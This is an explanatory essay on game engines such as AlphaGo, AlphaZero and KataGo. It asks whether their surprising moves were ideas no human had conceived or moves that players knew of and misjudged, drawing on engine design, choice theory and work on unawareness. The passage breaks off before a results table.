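# Superhuman moves in Go and chess: never thought of, or known and misjudged?

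## How Go and chess engines choose their moves

Go and chess engines are programs that play these games better than any human. Some of their winning moves have shocked the world's best players. The most famous is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and the Korean professional Lee Sedol in March 2016. Either nobody had thought of such moves, or players knew of them and wrongly judged them bad. Which explanation is right matters to anyone who must prepare for a stronger opponent or oversee an adviser more skilled than they are.

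### The two games

In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones don't move once placed, but a player can capture and remove an opponent's stone, or a connected string of stones, by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate spaces, called eyes, cannot be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. Each player tries to surround empty points, which become that player's territory. Under the rules in the British Go Association's *How to Play*, players score one for each point of territory and one for each stone they capture.

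The association estimates that moving first is worth about 7 points. White, who moves second, therefore receives compensating points called komi. Tournaments often set komi at 7.5 because the half point rules out a draw. When players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and places one handicap stone for each grade between them, up to nine, before White's first move. This makes a handicap stone a unit of strength too, so one player can be "two stones stronger" than another.

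Go players describe a move by its distance from the edge, counting the outermost line as the first. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) quotes a saying that the fourth line brings influence, the third territory and the second only defeat. Influence is the effect of stones on the area around them, and it's much harder to count than territory. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone. Players usually use it to reduce that stone's influence, not to attack it directly, according to Go Magic's *Katatsuki*. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) describes move 37 as a shoulder hit on the fifth line.

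Joseki are standard sequences of moves in Go, usually played in a corner. Players learn them much as chess players learn openings. One joseki that matters for the argument over engines begins with an invasion at the 3-3 point, which is on the third line from both edges of a corner.

Chess players count material in pawns, the weakest pieces. By convention, a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. Any trade of pieces is an exchange, but "the exchange" means the difference in value between a rook and a knight or bishop, so a player who gives up a rook for a bishop has lost the exchange. A player who does this on purpose is making a sacrifice, giving up material for an advantage that is harder to measure, such as an attack on the king or more room for the remaining pieces. Strong players can disagree about whether a particular sacrifice was worth it.

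In both games, ratings measure strength from results alone. On the Elo scale, only the difference between two ratings matters. A player rated D points above an opponent should score on average 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a point. A gap of 230 points gives an expected score of 79 percent. Silver, Huang and colleagues equate this gap with roughly one amateur grade in Go in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*.

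### How AlphaGo picks a move

No computer has time to follow every line of play in chess or Go to the end. Chess offers about 35 legal moves a turn over some 80 turns, which gives around 10^123 possible sequences. Go offers about 250 moves a turn over some 150 turns, which gives around 10^360. AlphaGo, built by the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, reduces the search with two neural networks (large mathematical functions whose parameters are adjusted during training). One narrows the choice of moves, and the other removes the need to play each line out to the end.

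The policy narrows the choice of moves. It takes a board position and assigns a probability to every legal move. DeepMind trained it to imitate strong players, using 28.4 million positions from 160,000 games on an internet server and adjusting the network to give high probability to the move the human had played. On positions held back from training, its top choice matched the human's move 57 percent of the time.

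The value estimate is a single number, the predicted result from a given position. When trained on human games, the value network memorised them and did badly on new ones, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share one result. Silver and colleagues therefore had a copy of the policy play against earlier versions of itself, adjusting it each time towards the winning side's moves. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80 percent of games. It then played 30 million games against itself, and the value network learned from one position in each.

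When AlphaGo has to move, it combines the two in a tree search, which repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. Starting from the current position, the search walks down the tree of moves examined so far. At each branch it takes the move with the highest sum of two numbers: the average result of earlier walks through that move, and a bonus. The bonus is large if the policy gives the move a high probability, and it shrinks with every visit.
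2. At the edge of the tree the search adds a new position, and the policy supplies probabilities for the moves from there.
3. The value network evaluates the new position. The 2016 program also played the game out to the end at great speed with a much cruder policy, and averaged the two verdicts.
4. The result goes back up the path, updating the average and the visit count of each move on it.

When its search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. Choosing the move with the highest average value would be riskier, because a move with few visits can have a high average by luck.

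The search therefore depends mostly on the policy early on and on the accumulated results later. A move with a tiny probability gets few or no visits at first. The engine can still end up choosing it, but only if its first evaluations are favourable. In practice the engine examines only a small part of the legal moves closely, as a human player does.

For the version of AlphaGo published in 2016, DeepMind had two policies that could guide the search, one trained to imitate humans and a stronger one trained by self-play. The human-imitating policy worked better. Silver and colleagues suggest that this may be because humans spread their choices over a varied set of promising moves, whereas the self-play policy had learned to concentrate on a single best one. That version, which beat the European champion Fan Hui, therefore got its candidate moves from a model of human play, which bears directly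 on how original its moves were. The version that played Lee Sedol had larger networks and a differently trained value network, but *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes it as similar in most regards.

The AlphaGo paper also includes an example from an informal game against Fan Hui. AlphaGo's search selected a move and predicted the best reply. Fan Hui played a different reply, but in his commentary after the game he preferred the one the search had predicted.

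### Engines that learned from self-play

AlphaGo Zero, the subject of that 2017 paper, used no human games. Its single network, which gives both the policy and the value estimate, began with random parameters, so it played random moves at first. In each position of its training games, the program searched using 1,600 walks, and the visit counts usually pointed to much stronger moves than the raw policy did. DeepMind then adjusted the network to bring its policy closer to those visit counts and its value estimate closer to the actual winner of the game. The improved network made later searches stronger, and those searches gave it better targets to train on. Humans supplied the rules, a scoring method, the grid structure of the board and its symmetries. After three days and 4.9 million games, the program beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

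If the policy gives a good move almost no probability, the search hardly visits it, and the next round of this training loop does not correct the policy. DeepMind therefore mixed random noise into the probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of one quarter, so that any legal move might be tried. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) reports informal tests in which this was sometimes not enough, because the search could try a good move suggested by the noise, get a negative first evaluation and drop it again. Wu's engine, KataGo, therefore guarantees such moves a minimum number of visits during training. An engine can thus miss a good move because its policy hardly proposes it or because its value estimate is wrong about where the move leads. The two explanations of human error differ in much the same way, since a player may never think of a move or may know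 it and misjudge it.

To see how much training without human games changed the play, DeepMind trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but was worse at Go, and AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". That may well be right, but the comparison doesn't show whether AlphaGo Zero played moves humans had never thought of or ranked familiar moves differently, since either would lower its rate of agreement with human games. AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from humans. Beginners learn the ladder, a capturing sequence that can run across the whole board, in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero mastered it only late in training.

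AlphaGo Master came between the human-trained and the self-taught programs. It used AlphaGo Zero's algorithm but started from human games and kept some hand-made features. Silver and colleagues rated all four versions in a tournament at five seconds a move.

| Version | Start of training | Best-known result | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | 3,739 |
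| AlphaGo Master | Human games | Beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40-day run) | Random play | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played without search, simply choosing the move with the highest probability. Search added more than 2,000 points. The probability that the policy alone gives a move, including a famous one, is a poor guide to whether the full engine will play it.

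AlphaZero applied the method to chess and to shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained a separate network for each game (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). The learning method is general, but the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) stresses that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion engine, after four hours of training, and then won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the other 72. During self-play it also independently discovered the twelve openings most popular with humans.

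KataGo matters because anyone can download and run it. Wu's main training run took the equivalent of about 1.4 years on a single graphics processor, compared with 74 years for a comparable engine from Facebook. KataGo too started from random play, although Wu gave the network some hand-made Go features as input. It also learned to predict the final score and the eventual owner of each point on the board, so a player can use it to estimate how many points a move gains or loses, as well as who is likely to win. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) called it the strongest publicly available Go system at the time.

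A policy's probabilities mean different things under the two kinds of training. A policy trained to imitate people gives a move a probability of one in ten thousand when strong players would hardly ever play it. KataGo's policy predicts the outcome of KataGo's own search, so a low probability there isn't evidence about humans. Even the imitating policy can't show whether players never thought of a move or considered it and rejected it, because it learned only from the moves they played.

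### Classical chess engines

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used an older design with no neural networks. Its speed was 200 million positions a second, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. Silver, Hubert and colleagues explain how such engines work using the 2016 version of Stockfish, and say Deep Blue's architecture was very similar. Programmers specify features of a position, such as material, king safety, pawn structure and how freely the pieces can move. They set the weight of each feature partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning, and the engine evaluates a position by adding up the weighted features.

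The search on top of this assumes that each side will choose what is best for itself. Its main shortcut is alpha-beta pruning. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level and is now examining another. If the opponent has a reply that wins a knight for nothing, the program can drop the move at once, because the opponent's other replies can't make it any better. This shortcut never changes the answer, but others rely on rules of thumb that can be wrong, such as the assumption that at least one move is better than passing.

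AlphaZero searched about 80 thousand positions a second in chess, and Stockfish searched 70 million. A classical engine like that version of Stockfish searches less selectively but examines far more positions, and it evaluates them largely by standards that grandmasters helped write. One would therefore expect it to surprise people mostly by calculating farther than they can. AlphaZero was not given those standards, so its evaluation of a pawn or an open line could also differ from people's. This contrast has since faded. *ChessQA* (2025), a test of how well language models understand chess, cites the Stockfish developers' 2020 announcement of a neural network evaluation, so players today use a different Stockfish from the one AlphaZero beat.

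### Moves and matches by date

The dates of the Lee Sedol match come from Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* and, for the second game, from Motherboard. Move 78 appears in Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*.

- February 1996: Kasparov beats Deep Blue 4–2 in Philadelphia.
- May 1997: Deep Blue beats Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in New York.
- October 2015: AlphaGo beats Fan Hui 5–0.
- March 9–15, 2016: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul.
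- March 10, 2016: AlphaGo, playing Black, makes move 37 in game two.
- March 2016: Lee Sedol, playing White, makes move 78 in game four and wins.
- January 2017: AlphaGo Master wins 60 online games against top professionals.
- April 2017: Baker and Fan describe AlphaGo's early 3-3 invasion.
- 2017: AlphaGo Zero beats the Lee Sedol version of AlphaGo 100–0.
- December 2017: DeepMind publishes AlphaZero's match against Stockfish.
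- November 2022: *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports wins against KataGo.
- 2026: the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo plays a match against KataGo.

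## What it means for a move to be unconceived or misjudged

Players of Go and chess can see every legal move. A beginner who pointed to each empty intersection on the Go board would eventually point to the one where AlphaGo played move 37. Players therefore can't be unaware of a move in the way a general can be unaware of a weapon the enemy has built. If nobody had thought of a move, they must have missed something more than the possibility of playing it.

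### What can be new about a move

Novelty can occur at four levels. The lowest is the single move, meaning a stone on a particular point in a particular position. Single moves in the middle of a Go game are nearly always new, but only because the whole position is. The next level is the type of move, such as a shoulder hit or an exchange sacrifice, which players recognise across positions. Above that is the plan, a sequence with a purpose, such as taking the corner now, letting the opponent build a wall facing the centre, and later making the wall worthless. The highest level is the concept that makes the plan look worth trying, which here would be an idea of how little a wall is worth while the other side can still reduce it. A player without that concept could foresee every move in the sequence and still judge the plan bad.

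People who disagree about a famous move may both be right, because they may be talking about different levels. For example, one person might say that no human would have thought of the move, meaning the plan, while another answers that players make shoulder hits all the time, meaning the type of move.

New plans are easy to find. Go has about 250 legal moves a turn, so there are roughly 10^24 ways to play the next ten moves, and people have thought of almost none of them. An unconceived plan is therefore interesting only if its purpose was also new.

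### Two ways to miss a good move

For a player about to move in a given position, let C be the considered set, meaning the moves the player actually thinks about, usually a small part of the legal ones. Let v(m) be the player's judgement of a move m, and v*(m) the move's true value. A true value exists because neither game involves chance or hidden information, so perfect play by both sides after m would lead to one particular result. Nobody can calculate that result for an ordinary position, so we have to use a strong engine's estimate, which is sometimes wrong.

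Now suppose the player chooses h although another move, g, is better.

- The good move g is unconceived if it is outside C.
- It is misjudged if it is inside C and the player ranks it too low, so that v(g) < v(h) although v*(g) > v*(h).

If players always choose the move they rank highest among those they consider, then

P(player plays g) = P(g in C) × P(g ranked first, given g in C).

This is just the definition of conditional probability, but it separates two quantities that a game record combines. Suppose strong players choose a certain good move once in 10,000 opportunities. Very different facts about the players could explain that rate.

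| P(in C) | P(ranked first, given in C) | Chance of playing it | Chance if everyone considered it | Chance if all who considered it ranked it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | Certain | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2 |

With 0.0001 × 1, hardly anyone thinks of the move, but whoever does plays it, so a coach would only have to point it out. With 0.5 × 0.0002, half the players consider the move and almost all of them reject it. Pointing it out would only double its chance of being played, to 0.0002, so the coach would have to change how players evaluate the moves they see. With 0.01 × 0.01, players rarely think of the move and almost always reject it when they do, so either remedy alone would get it played at most once in a hundred times.

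Even the 0.0001 × 1 case is far from "nobody had ever thought of it". If strong players meet positions of that kind on 10,000 independent occasions, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them considers the move. That player would also play it, so it would be in the records. For the whole community to have missed a move, the probability of considering it must be even lower, or there must have been few opportunities to play it.

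An average probability of 0.01 might mean that every player thinks of the move one time in a hundred, or that one player in a hundred always thinks of it and the rest never do. In the second case, the idea already exists and could spread as soon as that player explained it.

### What choices alone can reveal

Economists face the same problem when interpreting shoppers' choices. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) point out in *Revealed Attention* that a product may sell badly because buyers think little of it or because they never notice it, and a firm needs a different strategy in each case. Economists traditionally infer that a person who picks y when x is available prefers y, but this inference fails if the person never noticed x. For example, someone who looks only at the first page of search results may choose the best item there and miss one on the second page that they would have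 liked more.

Masatlioglu and colleagues get around this by observing how people's choices change when options are removed. They assume that removing an option a person wasn't considering doesn't change which other options the person considers. Suppose a buyer picks x, but picks something else when y is unavailable. The buyer must have been considering y, because otherwise its removal would have changed nothing. Since the buyer considered both and took x, the buyer prefers x to y.

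However, the method often leaves the important question open. In one of their examples, a person picks x from all three of x, y and z, picks x over y, picks y over z, and picks z over x. This person may like z best but overlook it whenever y is there, or may like z least and take it over x only because x goes unnoticed when those two are the only options. Both accounts rank x above y, but z could be either the best or the worst of the three. Perfectly consistent choices are even less informative, because they fit both a person who considers every option and one who considers only the option chosen.

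Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, model attention as probabilistic, which brings their model closer to the equation above. Each option a has a fixed probability γ(a) of coming to the agent's attention, and the agent chooses the best option that does. The probability of choosing a is γ(a) multiplied by (1 − γ(b)) for every option b that the agent ranks above a. The (1 − γ(b)) terms together give the chance that nothing better came to mind. If no option comes to mind, the agent ends up with a default, and one of the paper's examples is running out of time in a game of chess. Manzini and Mariotti prove that choice frequencies from every possible menu of options uniquely determine both the ranking and the attention probabilities.

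Their formula suggests an experiment for Go. Let u be the move players usually make in some position, and let g be the good move they make one time in 10,000. Suppose they rank every other move below both.

1. If g is misjudged, players rank u above it. Say they notice u with probability 0.9998 and g with probability 0.5. They play g only when they notice it and miss u, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.0002 = 0.0001.
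2. If g is unconceived, players would rank it above u but notice it with probability 0.0001. They play it whenever they notice it, so the frequency is again 0.0001.
3. Now forbid u. Players who had misjudged g choose it half the time, because nothing they prefer is left. Players who had not conceived of it still choose it once in 10,000 times.

Forbidding the usual move tests whether players think of g on their own, because the experimenter never has to mention it. If players rank several moves above g, the experimenter has to forbid those too.

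A serious difficulty is that the calculation holds attention fixed. Players who can't play their favourite move will probably look harder at the rest of the board, and may find g as a result. Manzini and Mariotti show that if attention can vary freely from menu to menu, any pattern of choice frequencies fits any ranking, provided every option has some chance of being chosen. So the experiment is informative only if players don't search much more widely after the ban, which one would have to check by other means.

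Ordinary game records are weaker evidence than this experiment because they contain no bans. Positions with different legal moves can't substitute for bans, because the values of the moves differ too. A Go player also normally has to play a move, and Manzini and Mariotti discuss a version of their model that fits this better, in which an agent who notices no option looks again until they notice one. In that version, when there are two options, we can't tell from the choice frequencies which one the agent prefers. The rarely chosen option may be a favourite that the agent seldom notices, or an inferior option that the agent takes only when they don't notice the favourite.

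These models also have no v*. Economists take the shopper's own ranking as the standard, so every error is an error of attention and the preferences themselves cannot be wrong. Go and chess have a standard independent of the player's opinion, so a player can misjudge a move.

### Unawareness and limited calculation

Game theorists have a stricter idea of not having thought of something, which they call unawareness. The survey *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) describes it as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. A player who can't tell whether the opponent will attack on the left or the right is merely uncertain, because they have both attacks in mind, while an unaware player hasn't thought of one of them at all. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern, 1985) builds a logic on the principle that people must be aware of a concept before they can have beliefs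 about it.

It may seem that an unaware person is just someone who gives the event a probability of zero. But a person can assign zero only to something they have in mind, and unawareness turns out to be surprisingly hard to fit into the usual models of knowledge. Those models list all the possible states of the world and treat knowledge as the ability to rule some of them out. Schipper sets out a proof, due to Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, that starts from three plausible assumptions:

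- People who are unaware of an event don't know that it happened, and don't know that they don't know.
- People never know that they are unaware of a specific event.
- People who are unaware of an event are also unaware of being unaware of it.

Suppose Ann is unaware of an event E. The last assumption implies that she is also unaware of F, the fact that she is unaware of E. The first assumption, applied to F, then implies that she doesn't know that she doesn't know F. But the second assumption rules out her ever knowing F, so "Ann doesn't know F" is true in every state of the model. In the usual models a person knows whatever is true in every state, so Ann does know that she doesn't know F. This is a contradiction, so Ann can't be unaware of any event.

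*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2005) responds by using several lists of states, some richer than others. An unaware person reasons with a poorer list in which the event can't be described. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, think the usual models can still work. The proof needs its assumptions to hold in every state, even those included only to describe what Ann considers possible, and they see no reason to require that.

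In a game, this means the players may not all have the same game in mind. Feinberg (2021), in *Games with Unawareness*, represents the situation as a collection of ordinary games that specifies how each player views it. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, give a small example. Alice can stop the game and collect 1, or pass the decision to Bob. Bob then chooses between an option that gives Alice 0 and one that gives her more than 1. In one equilibrium of the full game, Alice passes because Bob will choose the option that is better for her. If she doesn't know that this option exists, she stops. Her reasoning is correct, because in the game as she understands it, passing can only bring her 0.

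In chess, both players have the same list of moves but, as Halpern and Rêgo say, they aren't aware of all the consequences. Halpern and Rêgo suggest modelling this "computational unawareness" explicitly, with a placeholder for whatever a player can't work out. *Short Sight in Extensive Games* (Grossi and Turrini, 2012) also uses chess as its example of a game in which people must decide without access to the whole tree of possibilities.

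So it matters which kind of unawareness we mean. Fritz and Lederman distinguish three senses of "aware", each with a counterpart in Go and chess.

- **Attending.** In a Sherlock Holmes story, Inspector Gregory pays no attention to the fact that a dog did nothing in the night until Holmes mentions it. He had every concept he needed. A familiar type of move that simply doesn't occur to a player in this position is like Gregory's dog.
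- **Having the concepts.** A person with no concept of a black hole can't wonder whether there is one nearby, however hard they concentrate. The closest thing in Go is a plan whose purpose a player has no way of thinking about.
- **Being able to process.** Gregory could understand every word of a very long logical formula and still be unable to work out whether it is true. Many misjudged moves are like this. The player sees the move and knows the rules, but can't follow the consequences far enough to find out that it works.

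Unconceived and misjudged moves don't divide neatly into failures of awareness and failures of calculation. Given unlimited time, a player could go through every legal move and every reply, and would then make neither kind of error. Every good move is one the player could have worked out, so that can't distinguish the two failures. Unlimited time would not help Alice, because her picture of the game has no branch for Bob's second option. An unconceived move in Go is therefore milder than an unknown action in game theory, since a Go player can at least start checking every legal move, even though checking them all would take very long.

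A move's absence from decades of tournament games doesn't show whether players never thought of it or knew of it and misjudged it. *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021) describes situations in which a player remains unaware of an action because rational players never use it, so nothing ever reveals it. A good Go move could stay unknown for the same reason. But players who know a type of move and think it bad won't play it either, so they never see it succeed.

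### When an old judgement keeps a move out

Strong players rely on what they have learned about whole types of move, because they don't have time to consider every point on the board afresh each turn. Looking at 250 legal moves for twenty seconds each would take 83 minutes. They have learned, for example, that a certain shape is inefficient, that a certain exchange helps the opponent, or that playing on the second line leads only to defeat.

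Suppose a teacher once told a player that a certain shape is bad. Years later, that shape would win the game, but the player doesn't consider it. The move is outside C, so it is unconceived, but the player also knows this type of move and undervalues it. The move is therefore best described as unconceived as a single move in this position and misjudged as a type. In the equation, P(in C) is small because of the earlier verdict, and the player never works out v(g), so never compares it with anything.

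I doubt that this is a rare complication, and choice data are of little help with it.

Masatlioglu and colleagues note that their key assumption, that removing an unconsidered option changes nothing, holds both for people who don't know an option exists and for people who decide what to look at by weighing an option's likely value against the effort of inspecting it. They also show that if people first eliminate options by a rule that ranks them consistently, and then choose the best of what remains, their choices look exactly like those of people who overlook options.

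To test whether the rule kept a player from considering the move, an experimenter can tell them that the shape is sometimes good, without saying where, and then show them the position. If the player now finds the move, the rule was holding them back. If the move still doesn't occur to them, something else kept them from considering it. The hint also makes players search more widely, so a fair test would give other players an equally encouraging hint about an irrelevant shape.

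The rule may also predate the player. If a student's teachers all dismissed a type of move, the student may never have seen it and so have no opinion of it to correct. The move is then unconceived at both levels for that student, although the cause is a misjudgement that other people made long before.

Someone could attribute any unconceived move to misjudgement by inventing a broad enough type, such as "moves that look pointless", and saying that players misjudged it. That would make the distinction between unconceived and misjudged moves meaningless. A type should count as misjudged only if players could already recognise it and there is documented evidence that they thought badly of it before the engine played it.

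### How to tell the readings apart

Since choices leave so much open, the better evidence comes from what players say, where they look and how they react.

The most direct method is to have players think aloud while they choose. If a player names the good move and gives a reason for rejecting it, the move was definitely in C. If the player never mentions the move, that is much weaker evidence that it was not in C, because an expert may dismiss a move in a fraction of a second, before having anything to put into words. Talking may also change how the player searches.

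Eye tracking uses a camera to record where a player looks, so it can detect moves that the player considers but doesn't mention. But a player can look at a point without thinking of playing there. A Go player may look at an empty intersection to count territory, and a chess player may look at a square because an enemy piece could land on it. A long look is therefore only weak evidence that the player thought of the move, though never looking anywhere near the point is fairly good evidence that the move was unconceived.

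Unlike experiments on living players, old games and commentaries can show what the community knew. If a commentator discussed the type of move before the engine's game and called it bad, that is strong evidence of misjudgement. A few old games that contain the move show that somebody thought of it. But it is hard to decide what counts as the same move. In Go, a search for the whole position will usually find nothing, while a search for the nearest few stones may find hundreds of examples played for unrelated reasons. Researchers can get almost any answer by adjusting the search, so they have to define the type of move beforehand.

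The showing test is meant to separate the two failures. Players are shown the move without any explanation and asked whether they now rate it above their own choice. If they do, their judgement was sound and they hadn't thought of the move. If they still prefer their own move, they misjudge the one they were shown. Manzini and Mariotti describe a similar case in a restaurant, where a waiter brings the wrong dish, but one that the customer ranks above the dish they ordered. A customer who had overlooked it on the menu is pleased, while one who had seen it and wasn't in the mood is annoyed. Both would have placed the same order, so only their reactions distinguish them.

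Players taking the test know that nobody shows them a move for no reason, and may approve of it because they suspect that an engine chose it. The experimenter should therefore mix in decoys, moves that look just as strange but are bad. Approving 15 of 20 engine moves is very weak evidence of good judgement if the same player also approves 14 of 20 decoys. The experimenter should also limit the time, because a player with an hour to analyse may first think a move bad and then work out that it is good, which would look like sound judgement from the start. Famous moves are unsuitable because every strong player already knows they are good.

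A rejection is harder to interpret than an approval. Players may reject a move because they don't see the plan it belongs to, in which case they have misjudged the move only because the plan is unconceived. To help separate the possible reasons, an experimenter can show players the move alone, then the continuation the engine expects, and finally the engine's value estimate. Players who accept the move when they see it alone had missed only the move. Those who accept it after seeing the continuation had missed the plan or couldn't calculate that far. Those who see the whole continuation and still dislike the final position disagree with the engine about what such positions are worth. They may be weighing familiar things wrongly, or they may lack the concept that would make sense of the position. Finding out which would require teaching them the concept and testing them on new positions.

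## The case that engines found moves no human had thought of

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, believes that with move 37 the program found an idea people hadn't known about or anticipated. In a 2020 interview he said the move was outside "the domain of human knowledge of the game". He explained that Go players learn from a young age to play a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line, but AlphaGo played one on the fifth. Some players were so shocked that they thought the operator had made a mistake. According to Silver, people have since made the idea part of their own play.

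*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints his words alongside a new account by Marc Lanctot, who helped build AlphaGo and watched the match from DeepMind's London office. Lucas Baker, a colleague who knew Go well, was explaining the moves to the room. When move 37 appeared, he paused, then said he wouldn't expect to see it in a human game. The group spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan could be.

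Surprise alone doesn't favour either explanation, because players would also be surprised to see a strong program make a move that their teachers had called bad. Silver's remark about the third and fourth lines suggests that their teachers had done so. Lanctot's memory of the next hour or two is better evidence. He recalls that the people in London could see the move and still couldn't say what it was for, which suggests that no human had thought of the plan behind it. The strength of this evidence depends on how good those people were at Go and on the accuracy of Lanctot's account, which he wrote about ten years later.

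### Millions of small discoveries

Silver also makes a general argument from how the program learned. During self-play it constantly tries variations. When one works against its current self, the program adopts it and keeps experimenting from there. Silver calls these steps "micro discoveries". Each can be small, but after millions of them the program can arrive at ideas that no chain of human teachers and students ever reached. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. The dataset in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) contains only 118,348 high-level human games from 1600 to 2024. People played far more games than they wrote down, but they could build only on the ones they remembered.

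Fan Hui, in *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, explains another strange move in the same way. He and the world champions Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang studied a game that AlphaGo had played against itself. At move 20, White attached a stone in the corner, a placement so odd that Fan assures readers the diagram contains no misprint. He thinks AlphaGo developed the strategy over many games of self-play. The three professionals worked through many complicated continuations but reached no definite conclusion about the move.

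But Fan's explanation of why people don't play like this favours the rival view. He writes that players instinctively reject moves that clash with their training or might bring ridicule. To reject a move, they must recognise its type. Later in the same game, White ignored a local exchange that professionals regard as urgent and invaded elsewhere. Zhou saw the move and the likely continuations but still insisted he would have played the usual local move. Failing to think of White's move can't explain his choice, so either he misjudged it or AlphaGo's evaluation was wrong.

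Dharna and colleagues make a much broader claim, that systems trained by reward can create knowledge and don't merely fill gaps between the examples they have seen. They support it with a collection of 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, and write that machines have enriched games "with ideas no human had produced".

Some of the anecdotes fit this claim badly because people already knew the strategy and thought it was bad. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat top professionals partly by betting far more than the pot contained. Its developer Noam Brown says good players had long ignored such overbets because they associated them with bad players. One Diplomacy program formed all-in alliances, and the expert Markus Zijlstra says people get trained out of playing that way as they gain experience.

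In a better example, from small experiments with repeated games, a learning program independently found "extortion" strategies that game theorists had identified only within the previous fifteen years. Dharna and colleagues point out that the program could easily have found them first. This shows that a program can reach an idea nobody taught it, but we would need a record of what people knew to show that the idea was new.

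### The corner sequences AlphaGo Zero kept and dropped

AlphaGo Zero is a natural test case because it learned without human games and DeepMind tracked its progress. After three hours of training, it captured stones greedily, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours, its games showed a grasp of influence, territory and which groups could survive. At 70 hours, it was fighting several battles at once.

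Silver and colleagues also recorded when the program first played each of five joseki that are common among professionals, including the small avalanche, the knight's move pincer and a sequence called "attach and draw back". They counted a sequence's first appearance anywhere in self-play, in any corner or mirror image, which is an easy standard to meet in a run of millions of games. None of the five ever became frequent, and no axis on the frequency plots extends beyond 0.4 percent.

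A second timeline is more relevant because it shows the corner sequence that AlphaGo Zero played most often at different stages of training. At 10 hours this was a weak corner move, and at 47 hours it was the 3-3 invasion, which professionals also play. Later the program found a new variation of that joseki and preferred it. Silver and colleagues say AlphaGo Zero ultimately favoured joseki variants that were "previously unknown".

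Silver goes further in his interview, saying that over 40 days the program discovered all the joseki that humans play and then discarded some of them, such as the knight's move pincer. He says professionals now study the replacements and use them in top competitions. The published timelines support a more modest claim, because they cover only five human joseki and about 70 hours. In the best-documented case, a new continuation followed a familiar opening move. The novelty was in the plan, which is the kind of novelty that supports this view. But the paper includes no information on whether any professional had studied the continuation privately and dismissed it.

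AlphaGo Zero also agreed with people surprisingly often. After three days of training, its network's first choice matched the professional's move in 49.0 percent of positions. A larger network trained for 40 days reached 51.3 percent. The network that DeepMind trained to imitate human players reached 54.3 percent on the same games. So the networks that learned without human examples matched professionals only three to five percentage points less often. If humans had missed most of what matters in Go, the gap should have been much wider. The claim that engines found moves no human had thought of is more plausible if it is limited to a small number of ideas.

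Chess suggests how a community of players could miss even a few moves. AlphaZero began training with all twenty legal first moves for White equally likely. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* measures the spread of its preferences among them in bits, where each extra bit doubles the effective number of options. The spread fell during training from 4.32 bits, or twenty moves, to 2.86 bits, or about seven. Human players' choices, by contrast, became more varied over time. The spread was 0.33 bits in recorded games from 1400 to 1800, because nearly everyone advanced the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century it had reached 1.87 bits among top players, or nearly four moves.

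Humans started with one favourite move and slowly added alternatives, while the program started with every move and narrowed them down. A good idea far from the human favourite could go untried for centuries. Still, anyone in 1500 could see all twenty first moves, so these figures measure which moves players were willing to try, and players may have thought of others.

### What professionals did after 2016

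If engines revealed new ideas, human play should have changed once professionals could study with them. Shin, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), using more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They included only the first 60 moves of each game.

The quality score compares each human move with the move KataGo judged best in the same position. KataGo estimated the win rate after each of the two moves, and the score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. A player who chooses a move with a 47 percent win rate when KataGo's choice has 50 percent scores 97. The analysis took 10,000 simulated game patterns per decision, or 58 billion in all.

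To measure novelty, they found the move at which each game first departed from every earlier game in the database. If an earlier game shared a game's first nine moves but none shared its first ten, move 10 was the novel move. They subtracted that move's number from 60 so that earlier departures received higher novelty scores.

Quality had been comparatively flat for 66 years but rose sharply after 2016. Novelty also rose sharply, even though a growing database should push the first new move later and later, as it had until then. Shin and colleagues estimated how quality depended on period and novelty, controlling for the player and the move number. The table gives their results in percentage points of win rate, relative to ordinary moves before superhuman engines.

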